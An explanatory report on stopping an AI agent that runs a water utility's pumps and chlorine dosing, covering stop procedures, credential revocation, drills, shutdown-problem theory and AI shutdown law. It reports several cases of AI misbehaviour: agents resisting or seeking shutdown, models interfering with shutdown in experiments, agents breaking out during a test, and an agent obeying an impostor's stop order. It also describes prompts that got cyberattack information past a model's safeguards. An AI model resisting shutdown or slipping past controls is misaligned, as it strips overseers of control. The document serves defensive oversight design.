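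Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors who miss a planted error should be given a break, a different role or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. The company can lower this risk by keeping individual results out of decisions about pay. It should also be wary of measuring activity, because a supervisor who appears idle may be thinking. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

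The water company can compare new displays or alarm systems on a simulator before installing one. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used this design with 92 people, most of them young and all trained in chemical engineering, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23. The baseline group had no alarm rationalisation, while the group with the most support also had an AI system to help with decisions. Alarm rationalisation means cutting and ranking alarms so that operators see the ones that need action. The company could run the same comparison on a smaller scale and add faults in which the AI's advice is wrong.

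### Does the supervisor only take the blame?

A common objection is that a human supervisor mainly gives the company someone to blame. Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms concluded that people could not do what the policies asked of them, and that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual way of listing an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". (Legal duties have similar trouble, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the EU's oversight rules ill-suited to agents.)

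The objection applies to an operator who faces 200 requests an hour and sees only the agent's own dashboard. If that operator approves a dangerous dose, whoever designed the job is at fault. The objection is less convincing when the operator has time, independent information and the power to refuse, because such an operator can prevent harm that automatic limits would miss.

Planting errors in the requests that operators review helps to distinguish careless operators from those who miss errors despite doing the job properly. If trained operators catch 60% of the planted errors, managers know in advance that about 40% of similar real errors will get through. An operator who misses one has performed as expected, and the senior person who accepted the risk should answer for it. The company can still discipline someone who approves requests without opening them, but it needs to show that colleagues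 with the same workload did better.

The test results also limit what the company may claim. If operators at plant B fall below the ratio at which a veto is worth having, the company should improve their conditions or remove the approval step. If it removes the step, flow-based dosing should take over from the agent until plant B has an independent cut-off, because the agent should not set the dose alone without one.

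## Building and testing a way to stop the system

Stopping a whole agent is harder for a supervisor than refusing a single command, such as a change to the chlorine dose, because the agent may already have started other programs, passed on credentials and scheduled commands for later. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical study of shutdown, counts an AI system as shut down only when its sub-agents, the agents it started to do part of its work, have stopped too. Shutting the agent down also has to leave something else in control of the pumps and the chlorine dose.

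### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez compares four kinds of stop, the simplest of which is the stop button on an escalator. Anyone can see that a rider has fallen, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe.

In a chemical plant, stopping too abruptly can cause an accident. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. They also depend on instruments to detect problems. A gas release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Several alarms had reached the control room, but staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water.

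A stopped train endangers the one behind it. Under an 1898 London rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so, and after noticing no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

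AI agents combine these difficulties. The water company's model runs on a supplier's computers, the program that acts on its output runs on the company's server, and the effects occur at the plants, so stopping activity in one place can leave it running in another. An abrupt stop can also disrupt water treatment. Unlike a train, a capable agent may also find a way to avoid being stopped.

### What a stop has to cut

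| What staff cut | What this ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model service | New output from the model | The program, and instructions it has already received |
| The agent's process | The main program | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and copies on other machines |
| Sub-agents | Work the agent handed to them | Messages and credentials they have passed on |
| Credentials | New requests, wherever a system checks the credential again | Requests already accepted, and systems that have not learned of the change |
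| Network connections | Traffic on those connections | Routes nobody listed, and commands stored at the plant |
| Queued commands | Actions waiting to run | Changes already made |

Staff can also cut the electricity to the agent's server. Perez warns that this may destroy the logs investigators need, and it does not undo anything the agent has done elsewhere.

Staff may believe a stop is complete when it isn't. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a queue on another computer accepts a message from a task. An operator then cancels the task, revokes its credential and confirms that the program has ended, but a remote program can still act on the message. In the paper's tests, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing its authority at the source blocked an action that was already scheduled. Only an additional barrier at the system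 that would carry out the action did.

The stop functions built into agent software can have similar gaps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none fully enforced its own controls. Some actions took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout. In the five frameworks with an approval step, one action could go ahead while the agent was waiting for a person to approve another. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. It did not happen in more ordinary tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan then built a gate outside the agent that every action had to pass. It blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each change. The water company's gateway can serve as this kind of gate.

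Sub-agents need limits of their own. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control the output of any agent's model, and lets each agent pass on no more authority than it has. The company should also make a sub-agent's credential expire no later than its parent's and record which agent started it, so that one order can cancel all of these credentials. Some sub-agents may work for more than one party, for example by booking repairs for both the water company's agent and the office. Zhu and Wang would withdraw only the authority that came from the stopped agent, so that the sub-agent could keep booking repairs for the office.

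### The order of a stop

The physical process has to reach a safe state before the agent loses control of it, or at the same moment. A rail disaster in Quebec shows what can happen otherwise. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

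The water company could make a similar mistake. Suppose the agent has stopped the pumps at plants A and B to wait for cheaper electricity. If the company simply disconnects the agent, the local controllers will keep the pumps off and the tanks will drain.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power immediately, as the independent cut-off does to a dosing pump.
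- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. The main pumps need this, because an abrupt halt could burst a pipe.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on, for example so that a motorised valve can hold its position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. By analogy, a category 0 stop for an agent would immediately reject all its commands, and a category 1 stop would let it finish its current job first. A category 2 stop would resemble isolation, with the agent still running on its server. The agent and the machinery can need different categories. For example, if the company suspects an intruder, it should reject the agent's commands immediately but slow the pumps down gradually.

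The company's stop could work as follows:

1. An operator turns a switch in the control room. The local controllers start the fallback and ignore the agent's settings, and the gateway stops collecting its files. These changes must happen together, or the agent could reverse the first before the second took effect.
2. The gateway and controllers discard any of the agent's commands that they have not yet carried out. Staff cancel its jobs in other systems, such as repair bookings.
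3. The token service cancels the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents and issues no new ones.
4. The firewall cuts the agent's server off from the plant data and the model supplier.
5. Staff end the main process and all sub-agents.
6. The company suspends its account with the model supplier.

Steps 1 to 4 isolate the agent, and steps 5 and 6 shut it down. The shutdown can wait until investigators have copied the agent's memory. Cancelling the credentials before ending the processes matters because a main agent may replace any sub-agent that staff end, and sub-agents may keep running after the main agent stops. Without credentials, none of them can reach the plants.

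### The water company's timeline

Suppose the company had kept its direct connections to the controllers and let the agent run a sub-agent for each plant. At 3:00 a.m., a fault makes the sub-agents send a combined 20 wrong commands a minute. The operators need 3 minutes to notice and 5 more to decide what to do. They then end the main process but miss the sub-agents.

| Time | What happens | Wrong commands so far |
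|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | The fault begins | 0 |
| 3:03 | An operator notices pumps starting and stopping | 60 |
| 3:08 | The operators end the main process | 160 |
| 3:13 | Credentials valid for 5 minutes would expire | 260 |
| 4:08 | Credentials valid for 60 minutes would expire | 1,360 |

In the worst case, the surviving sub-agents have all just renewed their credentials and can send 1,200 more commands if credentials last 60 minutes, but only 100 if they last 5 minutes. If renewals are spread evenly, the averages are 600 and 50. With the permanent password the agent originally used, the sub-agents would keep sending commands until somebody found them.

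Once credentials expire quickly, most of the wrong commands come before the stop order, so the company gains more from noticing the fault sooner or limiting the number of commands. The redesigned gateway already limits commands by collecting at most 15 settings every five minutes, so it could accept no more than 45 from 3:00 to 3:13, even if nobody closed it.

The company could also cancel the credentials at 3:08 instead of waiting for them to expire, but a cancellation may not reach every system. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight gateways served by two relay computers. Both relays confirmed that they had received and stored a cancellation, but a deliberate fault kept one of them from passing it on. The four gateways served by that relay accepted all 112 requests sent to them, out of 225 in the whole test. A relay's confirmation is therefore not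 proof that access has ended, though the test does not measure how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose how many requests went to each gateway. In another test, with a live AI agent, the same fault let through 145 changes to files and databases after the cancellation, compared with none when every gateway enforced it. Short expiry times are a useful backup because they limit how long a credential works if a cancellation fails to arrive.

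### Why the stop must not depend on the AI

Building and testing a shutdown mechanism would be easier if the agent cooperated with its own shutdown. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) write that such an agent must turn off safely when people use the mechanism, neither block nor force its use, and otherwise pursue its goals effectively.

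Thornley's theorems explain why it is hard to build an agent that does all three. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the situation he studied, in which an agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent plans ahead and cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. It will prevent the press if it expects a better result from staying on, and cause the press if it expects a better result from being off. It has no reason to interfere if it values both outcomes equally, but an agent that can detect small differences will rarely find them exactly equal.

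Thornley also proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the button. An agent that counts only the next hour's electricity savings loses little if the company shuts it down, but one that counts the next ten years' savings may accept a large loss today to keep running. LLM agents may not have the consistent preferences that the theorems require, but the theorems still undermine the assumption that an agent trained to be useful will leave its off switch alone.

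Interruptions can also change what an agent learns. In a 2016 paper that Perez summarises, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a program trained by reinforcement learning may learn to avoid or seek interruptions if they happen repeatedly. For example, if operators switch off a dosing program whenever it raises chlorine in a storm, it scores nothing for those hours and may learn not to raise chlorine in storms. Only some learning methods can be made "safely interruptible", meaning that interruptions do not distort what the program learns. An LLM agent whose model stays fixed does not learn this way from day to day, but its supplier might train a later version on records of the interruptions.

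Penalizing disobedience does not fully solve the problem either. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no finite penalty can ensure that blocking a shutdown is never an agent's best choice, because a large enough reward could outweigh it. The stop command must rank above every other goal. Perez notes that even this solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can reach a safe state. Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. It does useful work only because it is too weak to reach that goal, and it would shut itself down if it became able to escape its limits. A waterworks using such an agent would still need a fallback, since the agent could switch itself off without warning.

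In several experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although Perez cautions that nobody knows how common this is in real use. The company can plan for such behaviour without knowing how likely it is, because the model can act only through conventional software. If the gateway rejects the agent's files, resisting the shutdown gives the model no extra control over the pumps. This works only if the agent cannot change the switch, the gateway or the fallback.

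### Stop orders from impostors

An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

The water company can reduce this risk by not involving the agent in handling stop orders. The switch in the control room needs no password, because the locked door already limits who can use it and a password could cause delay in an emergency. Orders from outside need more protection, so the gateway should accept one only if it carries the cryptographic signature of someone on a short list, and should check that this person is allowed to stop that plant. If the signature system fails, the person can phone the control room, and an operator can call back on a known number before turning the switch.

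The stop function should only start the fallback and cut the agent's access. Most of the damage the stranger did in Perez's example came from deleted files and transferred privileges, and a genuine stop requires neither. Restarting the agent should require separate permission, so that an impostor who stops it cannot restart it with different settings.

### The fallback

For the fallback, the old pump rules and flow-based dosing, to take over safely, the water company should make sure that:

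- the fallback runs on the local controllers and needs nothing from the agent's server, the gateway, the token service or the internet
- the controllers can load a stored set of safe chlorine targets, pump rules and alarm limits, from a copy that the agent cannot write to
- engineers compare the pump rules with current demand every three months, so that new housing does not make them obsolete
- a third operator can reach the control room within an hour
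- the company has enough staff to run the fallback for at least 72 hours, the length of the investigation assumed earlier.

The stored settings are necessary because stopping the agent does not repair what it has already done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not bring the plants back, and they take days to recover. The water company's tanks hold only enough for twelve hours of average demand, so its fallback must be able to restart pumps that the agent has stopped, as well as keep the others running.

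### The drill

The water company can base its drill on the stand-down drill that Homeland Security Newswire proposes, but it also has to check that the water stays safe. It should rehearse on a simulator first, then at one plant at a time while the other plants can cover for that plant.

The operators on shift know that drills happen but not when. An engineer starts one by showing them a planted warning sign, such as a report that the agent's account has changed an alarm limit. One operator decides whether to stop the agent and turns the switch, while the other takes over the pumps. A technician at the plant measures chlorine with a portable meter and stops the drill if the level falls below 0.5 or rises above 2 milligrams per litre. The engineer takes the drill's timings from the gateway and controller logs, not from the agent's own report.

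Before the drill, the engineer also gives the agent and its sub-agents harmless commands to send to a spare controller, some of them scheduled for after the stop. If any command takes effect after the stop, the stop did not shut everything down.

| What the engineer measures | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the warning sign to the stop order | 5 minutes or less |
| Last agent command that any controller accepts | Within 5 seconds of the order |
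| Confirmation from the gateway, the token service and every controller | All received |
| Planted commands due 10 and 60 minutes after the order | None takes effect |
| Chlorine leaving the plant | 0.8 to 1.2 milligrams per litre |
| Lowest tank level in the next 24 hours | 50% or more |
| A false stop order from outside | Rejected and reported |

(These pass marks are assumptions that the company would adjust to its own plants.)

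A missing confirmation counts as a failure, even if nothing else goes wrong. Zhu and Wang likewise classify a stop as indeterminate when evidence is missing, and never treat it as a success just because time has passed. Liu and colleagues require a confirmation from every gateway and independent evidence that no blocked action took effect. Their verdict covers only the gateways and time period that the tester lists in advance, so the company should extend the test if the agent can schedule jobs for the next day.

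The drill has to test whether people decide to stop the system, as well as whether the equipment works. Perez cites a finding from aviation that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Practice and reminders may help. After the fatal escalator accident in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though one case cannot show that the campaign was the reason.

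The company already plans to run plants A, B and C without the agent for one day a month each. Starting each of those days with an unannounced stop would give it 36 drills a year at little extra cost. Every three months, it should also stop the agent at all the plants at once while the sub-agents are running, and once a year it should test the fallback for 72 hours. After adding any new model, sub-agent or network route, the company should run another drill before restoring the agent's write access. If a drill fails, the agent should only advise until the company has fixed the fault and passed a repeat drill.

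Even after 36 passes in a row, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the stop fails less than about 8% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence, it would need 299 passes in a row. It could get these in ten months by testing the electronic parts on the spare controller every night, but it will always have fewer tests of the operators' decisions.

### Is the switch itself a target?

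A stop switch could give attackers a new way to interrupt a service, and people do misuse such devices. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 deliberate false alarms in a year. But hiding the switch is a poor solution. Washington's transit authority kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

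A good fallback limits the harm an attacker can do by triggering a false stop. On the earlier figures, extra staff and less efficient pumping cost the water company $120,000 over three days, so a false stop that staff recognise within a day would cost about $40,000. An attacker could do more harm by waiting until the fallback was out of service, so the company should keep the timing of any outage confidential.

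The company also has to weigh failed stops against needless ones. Suppose it has two independent ways to stop the agent, the control-room switch and a signed order to the gateway. Each fails 1 time in 100 when needed and causes a needless stop once in ten years. If either alone can stop the agent, the stop fails only 1 time in 10,000, but needless stops rise to one every five years. If the company requires both, needless stops almost disappear, but the stop fails about 1 time in 50. With a working fallback, a needless stop is much less harmful than a failed one, so either method alone should be enough to stop the agent.

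An attacker might instead try to disable the switch by cutting its cable. The company can prevent this by treating a lost signal as an order to stop, as railways have long done. The control room sends the gateway a signal every few seconds, and if the signal stops, the gateway rejects the agent's commands and the controllers start the fallback.

The objection is much stronger against a switch at the model's supplier that could stop every customer's agents at once. An attacker who gained control of it could force many utilities onto their fallbacks on the same day, and some of those fallbacks would probably fail.

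### Is there any single switch?

In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, compares a universal AI kill switch to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that companies control their own agents and block other people's agents. Reid and colleagues likewise say that an organisation cannot reach every agent in a system that includes other organisations' agents.

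The water company's control-room switch can trigger several cuts at once. It works at the controllers, which every command must reach before it can move a pump, so the company doesn't need a universal switch. Once the agent's credentials and connections are gone, any copy still running on an unknown server has no more access to the plants than any other outsider.

This answer is weaker for services that many organisations run together, such as payments or a regional power grid. Perez gives the example of the Conficker computer worm, which spread from 2008. Containing it took antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers, and nobody could force any of them to take part. Companies that share a system can agree in advance who will cut which connection and in what order, and rehearse it together. (The next section, "Who may order a shutdown", covers who could compel them.)

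A company can also prepare for agents it cannot stop. In the earlier example, price swings from the electricity supplier's agent led to a burst pipe. The water company cannot shut that agent down, but it can set its own pumps to run on a fixed schedule regardless of price.

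## Who may order a shutdown

The water company's operators can stop their agent, but other organisations may also want to stop it. The firm that supplies the model might discover a dangerous fault, the water regulator might lose confidence in the company, or the national government might decide that the model threatens security. They control different things, and some of them can stop an AI system only by ordering somebody else to do it.

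### What each party can stop

| Party | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as the water company | The agent's program on its own server, and the agent's access to its plants | The model, which keeps serving other customers |
| Vendor of the agent software | Any part of the software that it hosts | Copies on a customer's server |
| Model developer | The model service, for one customer or for all | Commands the agent has already sent, and copies of the model that other people run |
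| Cloud or data-centre company | The servers in its buildings | Programs that run elsewhere |
| Sector regulator | Nothing directly, but it may be able to order the operator to act | Firms outside its sector |
| National government | Nothing directly, but it may be able to order companies under its jurisdiction to act | Companies and models abroad |

A complete stop may require several of these parties to act together. Perez finds no law that provides for this, and none in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors that run the model or the power supply. He doesn't think the authority to order a stop has to belong to whoever controls the equipment. The law can instead require a company to maintain a working control and to use it when a regulator tells it to.

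### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez's finding that the system was not stopped in about 80% of incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He took 1,400 incidents from the May 2026 version. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the reports on each incident and judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

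In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Public bodies made about 41% of the stops. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. The other 632 could have been stopped, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among incidents involving physical harm, technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in only 13. Among those involving agents, technology was missing in 30 and authority in 5. If waterworks follow the same pattern, giving an official the power to order a stop will achieve little unless the operator has already built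 a way to carry it out.

These figures have several weaknesses. The database collects incidents, so it is less likely to include a system that somebody stopped before it did harm. Perez also counted only stops that interrupted the harm. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as "no stop", although no regulator could have intervened in the seconds available. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed their answers on five.

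The count of 506 also depends on a rule that treated harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a gap in the law. The figures for physical harms and agents depend less on that rule, but they are small, and Perez had not planned the comparison in advance. Also, 18 of the 51 physical cases involved chatbots and similar systems.

### AI laws in force

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Three of them (the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law) provide a way to stop a running system. Some of the others have little to do with danger. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

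The survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so it contains little about the powers infrastructure regulators already have.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26, an operator that has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Annex III classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

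These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

It is also unclear whether the water company's agent would count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health, which fits an agent that doses chlorine. But an explanatory passage describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. That description fits the chlorine cut-off better than the agent.

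A firm that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the supplier's obligations. If a water company turned a general-purpose AI system into a dosing agent that counted as high-risk, it could become responsible for building the stop function, even though someone else still controlled the model service. Perez points out that this can move the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

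National authorities in the EU can require a supplier to withdraw or disable a dangerous system within a period they set, of up to 15 working days. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no public authority has the power to use the stop button that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

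South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns of AI systems since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to shut down a system to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown mechanism, so an agency could ask a company to shut down a system that lacks one. Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can also require a suspension.

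The United States has no federal law on stopping a running AI system. An executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing of new models, and the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September does not mention halting a system. Two narrower rules concern AI in infrastructure. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires a company that lets AI control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, tells federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks minimum safeguards, though officials can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind private or municipal utilities.

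### Older powers over aircraft, drilling and trading

For decades, regulators have stopped dangerous technology without AI laws. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after the type's second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. As Perez describes, the order let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing, which was the safe state. The regulator lifted the order only after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed.

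Courts can limit such powers, though not always for long. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the halt because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the halt and issued a new one with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this had not breached the judge's order. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Other laws set time limits. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can go to court or, if that would take too long, issue its own order for up to 60 days.

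Financial regulators require trading firms to have their own way to halt trading. In late July 2012, the American firm Knight Capital began installing new trading software on its eight servers but missed one. When trading opened on 1 August, old code on that server began sending millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to a 2013 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

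EU trading rules require any firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Exchanges need one as well, so either the firm or the exchange can stop a runaway algorithm. The kill function does not undo completed trades, although exchanges must be able to cancel those in exceptional cases. These rules are a better model for waterworks than most AI laws because they require a working control and make clear who must have it.

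### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an example of officials acting to stop AI systems when no law covered the case. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, with stronger safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials, according to media reports summarised by Nolan (2026). Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get cyberattack information that Fable 5's safeguards should have blocked. Officials reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

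The administration and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The written order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. The company could not check nationality, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

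A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government has not published the letter or stated its legal basis. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to AI models.

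Anthropic disputed the evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read certain code and fix the flaws, and that a demonstration had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one flaw, but reports that all eight other models the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government disclosed no specific finding that others could check.

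Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Researchers from a Commerce Department centre tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing.

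The government and the company restored access in an orderly way. They identified a fault, fixed it, tested the repair and reopened access in stages. But the order itself was poorly suited to the problem. It restricted access by nationality, although officials were concerned about a way around the safeguards that an American could have used as easily as a foreigner. The result was a complete withdrawal that lasted more than 18 days for the public.

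### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a dedicated shutdown power in the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill had not become law by early October. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering an AI system to others as a service, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing power. The water company would be too small, but its model supplier might qualify.

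Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order these measures after determining that one of the following had happened outside testing:

- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or somebody else did
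- it behaved in a way nobody intended, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of damage
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing safety restrictions without permission.

The last of these requires no minimum level of harm. If the agent changed plant B's alarm limit to pursue a goal of its own, the Secretary could order the model's developer to act even if nobody had fallen ill. The response would have to be proportionate, so suspending the water company's account would be easier to justify than shutting the model down for every customer.

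*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and the June order, but the bill might not have covered either. It excludes structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied. Fable 5's problem was that users could get around its safeguards, which is not clearly on the bill's list.

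When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. They would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the text does not repeat this second requirement for emergency orders, where haste makes overlooking the risk of disruption more likely. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have made developers weigh the same risk before a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

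A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and a failure to reply would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Perez notes that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service. If a company waited for the Secretary's answer, a mistaken order could last a week, more than twice as long as the water company's 72-hour test of its fallback.

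### Public power or operator control

When an AI system controls a physical process, only the operator can order a shutdown fast enough. Overdosed water reaches plant B's outlet valve in 90 minutes, whereas users kept access to Fable 5 for more than four hours after the written order. The operator also knows things a distant official does not, such as how full the tanks are and whether the fallback is working.

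A public authority can know things that no single operator does. Suppose 40 utilities use the same model, and each utility's agent normally issues one command a year that nobody can explain. Together, the utilities would see three or four such commands a month. If a fault raised that total to 20, most utilities would still see one or none that month, and those that saw one might dismiss it. A regulator that collected their reports would notice the increase. Public authorities also have reason to consider harm that an operator might ignore because it falls on the operator's customers.

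The main objection to letting the government order shutdowns is that officials may abuse the power. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that personality clashes contributed to the June order, and that officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. OpenAI also objected, having delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

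However, officials issued the June order without any dedicated law, so refusing to pass one would not prevent abuse. A good statute could make abuse harder by requiring evidence, written reasons and review. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models under a transparent legal process. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks the government needs to be able to take a model offline for good reason, but argues that it had none in this case. The bill now in Congress would supply some of these protections. But a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would almost certainly obey before appealing, so even a strong appeal process would not prevent the first few days of a wrongful shutdown.

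Wider orders also interrupt more services. A shutdown by an operator affects its own plants, while an order to a model developer can affect all of the developer's customers at once. An order to shut a data centre, as in the British proposal mentioned earlier, could stop services that do not use AI at all. Perez therefore wants emergency orders to name the activity they are meant to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows they are still necessary. He would also require utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption.

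Developers cannot shut down every model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it runs the model on servers it controls, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download. Governments also have limited power abroad. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced the disputed code in Anthropic's tests, but the order against Anthropic did not restrict it. Perez discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. Such processors could be used to shut down downloaded models, but they would create a new danger for infrastructure, since a missed renewal could switch off many operators' systems at once.

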